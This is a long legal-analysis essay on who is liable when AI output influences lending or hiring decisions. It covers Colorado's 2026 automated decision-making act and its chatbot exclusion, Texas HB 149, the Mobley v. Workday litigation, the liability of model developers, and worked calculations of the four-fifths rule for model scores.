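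The act covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT) that materially influences a consequential decision, and calls it "covered ADMT". ADMT processes personal data and produces output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. A decision is consequential if it concerns access, eligibility, selection, pay or seriously worse terms in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by providing a score or recommendation.

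This is still fairly broad. As Zweifel-Keegan points out, a tool that only assists a human can qualify, and Colorado has no exemption for small organisations, whereas California's new privacy rules on automated decisions cover only tools that substantially replace human judgement at businesses above certain thresholds. Colorado does exclude tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. The finance company's screener is still covered, because "decline" is a recommendation and the loan officer nearly always follows it.

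The developer of a covered ADMT must give each deployer a general account of the system's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of training data as far as the developer knows them, and the system's known limitations and risks. It must also provide instructions for use, monitoring and human review, along with any other information the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices. The developer must announce material updates and keep records for three years.

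The 2024 act would have required developers to disclose reasonably foreseeable risks and explain how they had evaluated the system. The new act limits disclosure to what is "known", so a developer that has never tested for racial disparities may not know of any and may have none to disclose. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) invited comments on whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, and whether those that had done no testing should have to say so. The draft rules filed with the notice in August contained neither requirement.

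### The chatbot exclusion

The new act excludes chatbots from the definition of ADMT on two conditions. The exclusion covers technology that communicates with consumers in natural language to inform them, answer questions, make recommendations or generate other content. The loan screener may fall outside the exclusion regardless of those conditions, because it writes for a loan officer and never communicates with the applicant.

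The first condition is that the technology is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision. The finance company is a person, and it configured the chatbot to recommend loan decisions, so its screener fails this condition whatever the developer did. Davis Polk, a law firm, summarises the condition as covering chatbots "not presented or intended to be used in consequential decisions", which makes it sound as if only the developer's conduct matters. But the legislature could have limited the condition to developers, as it did in the act's liability section, where "by the developer" follows a similar list of verbs.

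Taken literally, this could mean that a chat product with millions of users becomes ADMT, and its developer loses the exclusion for all of them, because a single lender misused it. A court would more likely apply the condition separately to each use. The screener would then be ADMT, but the same chatbot would remain outside the act when someone used it to plan a holiday.

The second condition is an acceptable use policy that prohibits people from using the generated content in a consequential decision. The chatbot exclusion in the 2024 act also required a policy, but that policy had to prohibit discriminatory or harmful content. The legislature has moved from what the chatbot produces to what people do with it. (The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026), a proposed bill from March, already contained both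 conditions.)

A policy that allows lending decisions as long as a human reviews them would not qualify a developer for the exclusion, because it still permits the use. Banning only credit decisions would also not be enough, because the act lists six other areas. The exclusion is harder to claim if the developer also sells the same model to recruiters under a separate contract. The developer would presumably argue that the consumer chatbot and the recruiting service are different technologies with different policies, but the act does not define the boundary between them.

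But the act does not require the developer to enforce the policy. The technology must be "subject to" a prohibition, and the exclusion does not mention monitoring customers or closing accounts.

In the invented case, the developer does not need the exclusion because other provisions protect it. An earlier developer no longer counts as a "developer" if an unaffiliated company modifies its system in a way that changes the intended use. The finance company's instructions may be such a modification, but the act does not make clear whether writing instructions counts as modifying a system. Even if it does not, the documentation duties apply only where the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system to influence consequential decisions. The developer here did none of these things for that purpose, so it owes the finance company no documents.

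The answer would change if an account manager at the developer had helped to write the screener's instructions, or if the contract had described the product as a credit review assistant. The developer would then have configured or contracted for the use, and a general ban in its standard terms would give it little protection. It would have to supply all the documents, send notices of updates, and prepare for a share of liability if someone sued.

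### Sharing the fault

The new act does not itself prohibit disparate impact. For lawsuits under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, section 1707 provides that a developer or a deployer "may be held liable" when covered ADMT materially influenced the decision, and it apportions fault between them.

The first of these provisions, section 1707, could be important to companies that only train models because, unlike Title VII, it names developers. A plaintiff in Colorado could plausibly argue that the legislature has now made developers proper defendants under state law. A developer could also plausibly respond that the act creates no new private right to sue, so the plaintiff still needs an older statute that covers the developer.

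Suppose the developer had marketed its chatbot for lending, and a court found that unlawful discrimination had caused $500,000 in losses and assigned 80% of the fault to the finance company. The finance company would owe $400,000 and the developer $100,000. If the finance company went bankrupt, the rejected applicants could collect its share from the developer only under some other existing rule, because section 1707 does not make either company responsible for the whole sum.

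On the actual facts, the developer would not be liable under this section, because a developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The finance company is still liable for its own conduct, and using an automated tool is no defence.

The act also limits how contracts can shift liability. Software companies often make business customers promise to cover any legal losses. Colorado voids such a promise where it would protect a company from liability for its own part in automated decisions that break the state's discrimination laws. A developer that sells a lending product, for example, cannot fully shift its share of the liability to the lender. The limit does not apply to a developer that complied with its documentation duties if it had not intended or contracted for the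 use. Such a developer can forbid customers from using its model for lending and require a lender that does so anyway to cover the developer's legal losses.

### The attorney general's rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules before 1 January 2027, according to the department's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The department filed a first draft on 11 August 2026, revised it on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. The rules were still a draft at that hearing, and a final version may have been published since. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, wanted at least twelve months between publication and compliance. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) report that the October draft kept the January start date and that the department offered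 only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups urged the department to strengthen the rules.

The department had proposed two definitions of "materially influence". Under the first, a factor was trivial only if its effect was trifling or incidental. Under the second, an output can count as trivial if independent information played a significantly larger role. Crenshaw reports that the department chose the second, which favours companies whose staff actually examine each case. Both versions presume material influence if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker saw it and the decision agreed with it.

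A company can rebut this presumption by showing that its reviewer independently analysed substantial other information. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may independently reach the same answer as the tool. That will certainly happen, but the company is much better placed than a rejected applicant to prove what its own staff did. The finance company would struggle to rebut the presumption, since its loan officer reads only the summary.

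For developers, the most relevant part of the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) concerns companies between the model's developer and the business using it. Suppose the finance company had bought its screener from a start-up that built it on the chatbot. Under the draft, the start-up would be a "midstream developer". The draft's own example is almost exactly the same, a company that sells applications containing other companies' language models. The start-up would have to obtain the upstream developer's documents, as far as possible, and pass them on. But if the chatbot's terms forbid its use for lending, there may be no such documents. A start-up that wants a complete set would need a model whose developer sells it for credit decisions.

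Under the August draft, that developer would list the types of decision the model is and is not meant for, and say whether the training data included sensitive categories. It should also explain how to monitor the system, including by analysing aggregate data where appropriate, and how to identify the "reasoning and primary factors" behind an output. The last item suits a credit score better than a language model, which can write a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

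The finance company would need those factors for its own notices. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The August draft would also require the company to give specific reasons and, if a score was one of them, the score itself. The act lets a lender use its federal credit notice for this purpose if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements. But a lender using a forbidden chatbot might not be able to state the true reasons in either notice.

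### Texas and the requirement of intent

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149), which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent.

In the loan case, neither company has violated this section, because the finance company wanted to save time and the developer wanted to sell a chatbot. The ratio of 0.70 does not change that, and neither would a ratio of 0.30 without other evidence. But the words "by itself" leave the attorney general free to combine a disparity with other evidence. If an internal message showed that the finance company kept an instruction about postcodes because it screened out Black applicants, the same figures would be part of a strong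 case.

If the finance company were a federally insured bank, it would count as complying with this section as long as it followed all federal and state banking laws. The section limits only what counts as intent under HB 149. It does not and could not prevent an applicant from bringing a federal claim.

The Texas act also bars a court from finding a developer liable because "another person" used its system in a way the act prohibits. Unlike Colorado's protection, this one does not depend on what the developer marketed or what its terms forbid. The developer's ban on using the model for lending would help it in Texas mainly as evidence that it did not intend the discrimination.

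The Texas statute also gives a defence to a company that discovers a violation through testing, outside feedback or, if it follows a recognised risk framework, internal review. The text of the defence does not mention fixing the violation, but a company that fixes it within 60 days of the attorney general's notice can avoid a lawsuit. The defence is poorly suited to a ban on intentional discrimination, because a company usually knows what it intended without testing.

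HB 149 does not require a developer to write a model report or bias assessment in advance. But a single consumer complaint through the attorney general's website is enough for the attorney general to formally demand information from the developer. This can include a description of the system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs and known limitations, and any metrics the developer uses to evaluate it. A court can impose penalties of up to $200,000 for each violation it considers impossible to cure, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

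For the chatbot's developer in the invented case, the duties come out as follows.

| Law | Train | Test | Document | Prohibit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act (never in effect) | No duty for lending, which it did not intend | No express duty, but documents had to describe any bias evaluation | Arguably foreseeable uses, training data and steps against bias | Nothing required; a ban on lending limited the duty of care |
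| Colorado's 2026 act (from 1 January 2027) | No duty | No duty | Nothing, unless it markets, configures or contracts for such decisions | All consequential decisions, if it wants the chatbot exclusion |
| Texas HB 149 (since 1 January 2026) | Not with intent to discriminate unlawfully | No duty, though testing can support a defence | Nothing in advance; it must answer a formal demand | Nothing required |

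(A later section deals with xAI's suit against Colorado and the FTC's objections to state AI laws.)

### Should a use policy protect the developer?

The argument for use policies is that the lender chose the purpose and decided how much to rely on the answer, as Duke Power did with the Wonderlic test. Only the lender can find out whether the screener's recommendations predict repayment. The lender also ignored the developer's clear warning, and making the developer pay would reward the lender for doing so. Rejected applicants can still hold the lender responsible, since Colorado leaves it fully answerable for its own conduct.

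The argument against this approach is that a developer can ban a use just by adding a sentence to its terms. A use that everyone can foresee then becomes, legally, one the developer did not intend. In Colorado, even actual knowledge of the use may make no difference. The documentation duties can arise when a developer becomes aware that customers are using its system for consequential decisions, but only if that use is consistent with the "intended and contracted uses". A developer that discovered a thousand lenders breaking its terms could therefore argue that it had no new duty to any of them. The attorney general would have a good argument that a company that knowingly collects fees from a thousand lenders does intend the use, whatever its terms provide, but would have to convince a court.

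The Colorado rule may also discourage useful research. A developer can be responsible for a use it has "documented", so a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing a study of how the model treats loan applicants, in case someone later cites it as evidence that the developer intended the model for lending. A court should, and probably would, distinguish warning about a use from encouraging it, but a developer can avoid the dispute entirely by not running the study.

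A Colorado deployer has to pass on details about the system only to the extent that the developer supplied them, so an applicant rejected by a forbidden screening tool could end up with less information than one rejected by a properly licensed tool.

The objection is most persuasive when the disparity comes from the model itself. If the chatbot learned in pre-training to associate certain names or neighbourhoods with unreliability, fifty lenders using it might all reject some of the same people for the same bad reason. Each lender can change its instructions or switch to another model, but only the developer can retrain this one. Dividing responsibility by intended use leaves the developer with no duty to look for the fault, even though it is best able to correct it.

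On balance, a use policy is a fair reason to excuse a developer from validating a model for a hidden use, but not once the developer knows about that use. A better rule would protect developers only if they took reasonable steps to enforce their bans and acted on misuse they discovered. Enforcement would mean examining what customers send to the model, and a bank's customers may not want a software company reading their loan applications. But a developer could do a good deal without reading individual files, such as checking for accounts with standing instructions about credit decisions.

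Until a legislature writes such a rule, disputes in Colorado will probably depend on sales presentations, set-up calls and customer contracts, which can show what a developer intended. Neither state's protections limit federal claims, and federal courts have begun to consider whether AI vendors are liable under much older laws.

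## When does a language model's output count as a decision, and who answers for it?

An employer that lets a language model choose whom to interview is responsible for the result under Title VII. A company that sells hiring software may also be responsible, under a theory that a federal judge in California accepted in 2024 in *Mobley v. Workday*. The only defendant in that case is the software vendor, so it leaves open whether the theory also applies to a company that trained an underlying model. These questions arise only when somebody uses the model's text in a way the law covers.

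### One model, five uses

Suppose a hotel chain wants to hire 30 front-desk managers and pays for access to a general-purpose model. Its staff use the model for four tasks, and an applicant uses the same model at home for a fifth.

| Use | Practice a plaintiff could name | People affected | Who chose the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking applicants | Scoring every application and interviewing the top 60 | Everyone who applied | The hotel chain |
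| Summarising résumés | Giving the recruiter summaries instead of résumés | Everyone who applied | The hotel chain |
| Drafting a job advert | Publishing the draft and applying its requirements | Applicants, and people the advert put off | The hotel chain |
| Advising on salary | None, as far as the model is concerned | The applicant who asked | The applicant |
| Contacting candidates | Letting an agent search profiles and send invitations | Qualified people the agent could have found | The hotel chain, though the agent generates the search terms |

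Ranking is the easy case, because existing law applies to it directly. Suppose 300 white people and 300 Black people apply, and the 60 with the highest scores get interviews. If 40 of them are white and 20 are Black, the selection rates are 13.3% and 6.7%, an impact ratio of 0.5. The person in 61st place lost an interview because of a score, and nobody looked at the application again. The chain may have a good defence, but it can't plausibly deny that it used a practice to make a decision.

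With summaries, the law applies only through a later human choice. The model writes a paragraph on each applicant and a recruiter picks 60. If the paragraphs mention leadership experience more often for white applicants than for Black applicants with similar résumés, the recruiter may pick more white applicants as a result, or may have picked them anyway. One way to find out is to have recruiters choose from the full résumés and compare. (Zollo and colleagues simulated this arrangement with a second language model standing in for the recruiter, an experiment the next section covers.)

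The job advert may or may not count as a decision. Suppose the model adds "bachelor's degree required" to the draft because many adverts for managers contain that line. Nobody at the chain asked for it, but the chain publishes the advert and rejects applicants without degrees. That is close to what Duke Power did in *Griggs*, and the law applies directly to the requirement, whether a person or a model came up with it.

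The claim is much harder to prove if the model only gives the advert a tone that puts some women off. Title VII separately bans adverts that indicate a preference for one sex or race, but a phrase like "relentless competitor" probably doesn't do that. Selection rates also exclude women who never applied. Even if the advert halved the number of women applying, the chain could interview 10% of male applicants and 10% of female applicants, a ratio of 1.0. The Uniform Guidelines make some allowance for discouraged applicants, but a plaintiff would need evidence of who would otherwise have applied.

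The salary advice involves no covered decision. A woman with a job offer from the chain asks the model on her own phone what salary to request, and it suggests $58,000. It suggests $62,000 to a man with the same experience. She asks for less and gets less, but the chain never used the model on her, and the model's developer is neither her employer nor acting for her employer. If the chain simply pays what people ask for, she may be able to challenge that practice, or bring an equal pay claim if a man earns more for equal work, but neither claim would cover the model's advice. If the chain instead put the model on its careers site to advise applicants about pay, the advice would be part of how the chain treats them.

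The last use involves an agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as searching websites and sending messages. The chain tells it to find 200 promising people, write to them and book interviews. If an invitation is the only way to be considered, the law applies directly, because choosing whom to invite decides who gets a chance at the job. If the chain also advertises openly, a person the agent skipped could have applied anyway, so the causal link is weaker. This stage has no applicants to count, so the comparison would have to be with qualified people in the labour market, as in *Wards Cove*. The agent may also keep changing its practice, searching for hotel-school graduates on Monday and former cabin crew on Tuesday, so a plaintiff would probably have to challenge the whole arrangement.

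### Allocating an opportunity and influencing someone who does

These uses differ mainly in how much of the decision the output determines. The output allocates an opportunity when the employer uses it to determine who goes forward, but only influences the decision when a person with other information still has to choose.

How a recruiter uses a model's output is a better guide to whether it functions as a decision than the output's format. A recruiter with 600 written assessments to read in one afternoon will probably treat "weak fit for this role" as a low score. A numerical score has no effect if nobody opens it. Useful evidence includes what information the recruiter had, how long they spent on each person, and how often they departed from the model's apparent recommendation.

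The distinction matters less to the employer than to the company that supplied the summaries. The hotel chain is responsible for both the summaries and its recruiter. Plaintiffs can challenge the recruiter's judgements under *Watson*, or the whole process if nobody can separate the effect of the summaries from that of the recruiter. So "a human made the final decision" is a weak answer from an employer, but a much better one from the supplier, which didn't hire the recruiter and can't control how the recruiter uses the summaries.

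### How Workday became a possible "agent"

Workday sells human resources software, including a platform that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied through the platform for more than 100 jobs he was qualified for, and that every employer turned him down. One job at Hewlett Packard allegedly matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another time he applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. In 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers.

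The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the law firm Proskauer, he had not alleged whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or some combination. He filed again, and the EEOC submitted a brief arguing that a vendor whose software refers or rejects applicants is an "employment agency" (*Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers*).

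Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She held that an employment agency finds candidates for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But she accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers. Title VII and the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Courts elsewhere had held that a third party counts as an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Lin found that rejecting applicants is such a function, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated it to Workday's software.

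Workday objected that it only supplied software. According to *Can AI Discriminate?*, it described its product as a "configurable software tool" and argued that Mobley had not alleged it dictated the inputs or criteria. Lin answered that the function the employer delegated matters, not how the agent performs it. She relied on an older case in which a benefits administrator had used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The administrator was liable as an agent, and it would make little sense to let it escape liability by selling employers a program that did the same calculation.

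The judge also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in determining whom to hire. The provider of the email service that delivers the rejections is not an agent either. Workday's tools were different because, according to Mobley, they recommended some candidates and rejected others.

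In a much-discussed hypothetical, Lin imagined a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so without agency liability, it seemed, nobody would be liable. This is a strong argument for agency liability in intentional discrimination cases but a weaker one in disparate impact cases, because an employer is liable for an unjustified disparate impact whether or not it knows why its tool rejects people. The claims that survived in *Mobley* are disparate impact claims. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.

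The evidence at this stage was thin. Mobley had no figures for other applicants and no access to the software. Lin inferred a disparity from Mobley's rejection by every employer, the rejections sent in the middle of the night, and allegations and published research about biased training data. That was enough to let the suit continue, but it would fall far short of proving a disparate impact at trial. One person's rejections, even 100 of them, can't show whether race, age, disability or something else was responsible.

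### The age discrimination collective

Four more applicants over 40 joined Mobley, and in May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which people have to opt in to join. The plaintiffs had to meet only a low standard at this stage, roughly that they had plausibly alleged a common policy. The only immediate effect was that other applicants could be notified of the suit.

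The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) is the more useful of the two orders for deciding what counts as a decision. Workday argued that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could have been denied one. But its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and rates the match for the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court held that participating in a decision covers more than automatic rejection, and that a "low" score could count as the denial of a recommendation. It left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" could count too.

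Her definition of the collective includes an applicant if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or the system rejected the applicant automatically. It excludes applicants screened only on criteria the employer chose, because Workday's role is then like that of the spreadsheet maker.

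The hotel chain's ranking would fit this definition if a vendor supplied it. A summary that ends "weak fit" probably would too, but one that neutrally lists a person's last three jobs probably wouldn't, even if it leaves out the person's best job. That seems the wrong result for the applicant. But Lin was defining who could join one lawsuit, and a court deciding a case about summaries could draw the line elsewhere.

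The order also treats the denial of an equal chance to compete as an injury in itself. An applicant who asks the court to stop the practice needs to show that the tool denied them that chance and that they intend to apply through Workday again. They don't have to show that they would have got the job, though their qualifications could become important if they seek damages.

Workday warned that the collective could include hundreds of millions of people, since employers had used its platform to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period. Lin replied that the size of an alleged wrong was no reason to keep people from hearing about it. By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the collective.

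### Rulings and filings in 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute lets only existing employees, not applicants, bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive reports that she also held that earlier rulings in favour of applicants still stood after the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies. Workday asked for an immediate appeal, which she had refused by early July. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing says commentators made too much of the March order and sums up its effect as "not much, carry on". That fairly describes its effect on the lawsuit, although a ruling for Workday would have ended the federal age claim for all the applicants.

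The June ruling on California law was more significant for technology companies. The plaintiffs had added claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act, and Workday argued that the Act couldn't cover people outside California applying for jobs outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin let the claims proceed because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its tools from its California headquarters. HR Dive reports that Workday did not challenge that allegation.

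Lin also relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable under the Act for what it does on the employer's behalf. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to establish an employer's liability to establish Workday's. In 2024 Lin had dismissed an earlier California claim, for aiding and abetting discrimination, partly because Mobley had not alleged what any particular employer did wrong or how Workday knew about it, neither of which a direct claim requires.

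The same ruling let one plaintiff argue that the tools screen out people with disabilities by picking up indirect signs such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. She also struck out a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools in its own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Workday denies all the claims. A spokesperson says in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) that its tools consider only qualifications, do not make hiring decisions and are rigorously tested for harm to protected groups.

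The plaintiffs have not been able to see those tests. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page records a ruling, reported on 1 June, that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data. This gives every AI company a reason to run its tests through lawyers. However, a company ordinarily can't rely on privileged results in its defence while refusing to let the other side examine them.

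By late September the plaintiffs had also asked to turn the case into a class action, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Lin is scheduled to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday's filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes, attack the idea of a common policy. The plaintiffs challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match, a second matching tool called Spotlight, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built them, that they learned from different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who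 joined. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. (Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for ages.)

Workday's most interesting argument is that the plaintiffs report rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not. This undermines the inference that let the case begin, because if people fail as often without the AI, their failures don't show that the AI caused them. But it doesn't prove that the AI did not cause them, since nearly everyone who applies for jobs online is rejected or ignored most of the time. A useful comparison would need success rates for older and younger applicants at both groups of employers.

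So far, Lin has held that a software vendor can be an employer's agent, that a score can be part of a decision, and that applicants can bring age discrimination claims and claims under California law. She based these rulings on allegations. Nobody has proved that Workday's tools disadvantage older, Black, female or disabled applicants, that the tools rather than recruiters caused any rejection, or that customers handed over their screening. A trial judge's rulings don't bind other courts, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above her, has not reviewed them.

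The federal government's change of position may weaken the agency theory less than it first appears. Lin did not mention the EEOC's brief when she accepted the theory. Chang (2026), in the *Stanford Law Review Online*, argues that the theory rests on the common law of agency, the judge-made rules about acting for someone else, so withdrawing EEOC guidance does not remove its basis. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion against disparate impact does not extend to age claims, the part of *Mobley* that has progressed furthest.

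### From the vendor to the model's developer

Now suppose the hotel chain buys its ranking tool from a vendor that built it on another company's general-purpose model. The vendor wrote the instructions, the chain set the cut-off, and the developer runs the model on its own servers, so each controls only part of the hiring process. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) observes that employment discrimination law assumes the employer controls the whole process and can therefore both be held responsible for the problem and fix it.

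The developer falls between Workday and the spreadsheet maker on delegated function. A spreadsheet sorts by whatever column the employer picks, but a language model told to find "people with management potential" has to apply criteria the employer hasn't specified. In that respect it participates in the decision much as Workday's tools allegedly do. But the chain delegated screening to the vendor, and the vendor bought text generation from the developer. A plaintiff would have to argue that the vendor passed the hiring function on to the developer. That is easier to argue if the developer's servers process every application than if the vendor downloaded the model and runs it without the developer's involvement.

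Chang's account of the theory makes this step harder. Under common law, an agent agrees to act on someone's behalf and under their control. A vendor with a contract to screen the hotel chain's applicants arguably does both. A developer that sells the same service to a million customers has not agreed to act for a chain it has never dealt with. The theory's basis in common law protects it from changes at the EEOC, but may also prevent it from covering much more than vendors of the first kind.

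Knowledge of the use can supply some of what is missing. Disparate impact does not require the developer to know about a disparity, but it is hard to agree to perform a hiring function without knowing that hiring is involved. A developer that sees only anonymous requests is in a strong position. One whose engineers help the vendor test its ranking tool on old applications is in a much weaker one, and one that sells a recruiting agent under its own name has become a vendor. If that agent finds candidates, the developer may even be an employment agency, the category that did not fit Workday. (Lin left open whether disparate impact claims are available against employment agencies at all.)

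The developer has a stronger case against liability when others control the instructions and thresholds. Suppose that of 300 white and 300 Black applicants, 30 white and 15 Black applicants score above 80, while 180 and 162 score above 60. A cut-off of 80 gives an impact ratio of 0.5, and a cut-off of 60 gives 0.9. The hotel chain's choice of cut-off therefore determines whether the same scores pass the four-fifths rule. The vendor's instructions could matter just as much, since asking the model about "cultural fit" may produce a different ranking from asking about experience with booking systems.

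Fine-tuning by the vendor makes the developer's part harder to isolate. Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, compare the problem with product liability, where the maker of a component is generally liable only if the component itself is defective or the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product. They argue that adapting a model changes the model itself, and that afterwards nobody can separate the component from the product. This may be too pessimistic about what evidence could show. An expert could run the original and fine-tuned models on the same résumés with the same instructions. If the gap appears only after fine-tuning, the developer has a good defense. If the original model already shows it, the plaintiff has important evidence of the developer's part, although the comparison would not divide the blame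 exactly.

### Should the developer be liable?

The best argument for developer liability is that some disparities are visible only across many employers. Suppose 500 small hotels use tools built on the same model, and each has 40 white applicants and 10 Black applicants. Each interviews 16 of the white applicants (40%) and three of the Black applicants (30%). No single hotel's figures prove much, because one more Black interviewee would close the gap. Together, the hotels have interviewed 8,000 of 20,000 white applicants and 1,500 of 5,000 Black applicants, a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. If the hotels and their vendors have nothing else in common, it is natural to suspect the model, but an applicant who could sue only individual hotels might lose every case.

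Workday's defence adds to this argument. The company argues that its three features have no common component because different companies built them from different data. Where many vendors build on one language model, the model could be that common component. Wang and colleagues generally favour regulating uses over regulating models, but they also reject a complete exemption for upstream companies, which keep control of core components and, being few, have immense market power. Disparate impact claims also avoid a common obstacle to suing developers, the need to prove a guilty state of mind. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025) identifies this requirement and difficulties of proof as reasons why liability is hard to establish under many US laws, and the difficulties of proof remain in a disparate impact claim.

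One argument for holding only deployers liable starts from the employer's defence that its practice is related to the job. A developer whose customers hire hotel managers, nurses and welders doesn't know the jobs, didn't write the criteria and usually can't see who was hired or how they performed. If the developer were liable for the disparity, it would depend on its customers for the evidence it needs to defend itself. Deployers have that evidence, and they can stop using the tool immediately. A weaker argument draws on an analogy Wang and colleagues use to explain the law's reluctance to blame makers of general-purpose tools, which is that we don't hold telephone companies liable for crimes planned over the phone. The comparison is imperfect because a telephone doesn't rank callers the way a model can rank applicants.

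This second argument is the better reading of current federal law. Title VII makes employers and their agents liable, and a developer does not act for an employer merely by training a model that someone else turns into a hiring tool. If the developer builds the hiring product, helps to configure it or sells it for screening, it has taken on part of the hiring function and the *Mobley* theory should apply. Under this reading, the case of the 500 hotels has no good answer. A legislature could provide one by naming developers in the statute, as Colorado has done in its rules on sharing fault.

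Applicants who sue a hotel or vendor can demand evidence from the developer even though it is not a party to the case. The developer's records might show whether the original model had the same gap. But if the developer tested the model through its lawyers, the privilege ruling in *Mobley* suggests it may be able to withhold the results.

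## Can the four-fifths rule be calculated for open-ended output?

The four-fifths rule can be calculated for open-ended output, but only for a particular use of a model in which somebody relies on its output to choose among people. A developer can't calculate an impact ratio for the model itself, and two employers using the same model can get opposite results under the rule.

### What has to be fixed first

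To calculate selection rates, the employer has to decide who is in the applicant pool, which outcome counts as favourable and, if the model produces scores, what the cut-off is. The scores depend on the task, the model's settings and the prompt (the text the model receives, including its instructions).

The hotel chain in the previous section made all six choices when it had a model rank its applicants and interviewed the top 60. The settings are the easiest choice to overlook. Many systems let the deployer choose how random the model's answers are, but even the least random setting doesn't always make them repeatable. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) sent a model three identical requests at that setting and got two different decisions. An employer therefore needs a rule for which answer counts, such as the first one or the average of five, and has to apply it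 to every applicant.

The four-fifths ratio can be calculated for open-ended output, but it means little when there is no selection. Suppose a hundred managers use a model to write reference letters. A researcher could have a second model rate the warmth of each letter out of ten, count seven or more as favourable, and divide one group's share of favourable letters by another's. But the researcher made up that cut-off, so nobody gains or loses a job by reaching or missing it. A plaintiff would do better to find out who was hired from each group.

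### How one model can pass and fail

Suppose the hotel chain has the model score each applicant from 0 to 100. Scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, within each group, with a mean of 70 for white applicants and 68 for Black applicants. Both groups have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 10 points. The means are therefore 0.2 standard deviations apart, so the two curves overlap by about 92%.

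If the chain interviews everyone who scores above 70, it interviews 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.84, so the chain passes the four-fifths rule. If it has only a few jobs to fill and raises the cut-off to 86.4, it interviews about 5% of white applicants and 3.25% of Black applicants. The ratio falls to 0.65, so the chain fails the rule.

For a cut-off *t* standard deviations above the higher group's mean, and a gap of *d* standard deviations between the groups, the formula is:

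impact ratio = [1 − Φ(*t* + *d*)] ÷ [1 − Φ(*t*)]

Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below a point *x* standard deviations above its mean. With *d* fixed at 0.2, the ratio depends only on how selective the employer is.

| White applicants interviewed | Black applicants interviewed | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.9% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| 36% | 28.8% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 14.9% | 0.74 |
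| 5% | 3.25% | 0.65 |

The ratio falls because a two-point difference has a larger effect when the cut-off is high. When the cut-off is near the middle of the curve, many people in both groups score well above it, so two points affect only a modest share of them. Few people score above a cut-off of 86.4, and a two-point disadvantage there removes about a third of those who would otherwise have passed.

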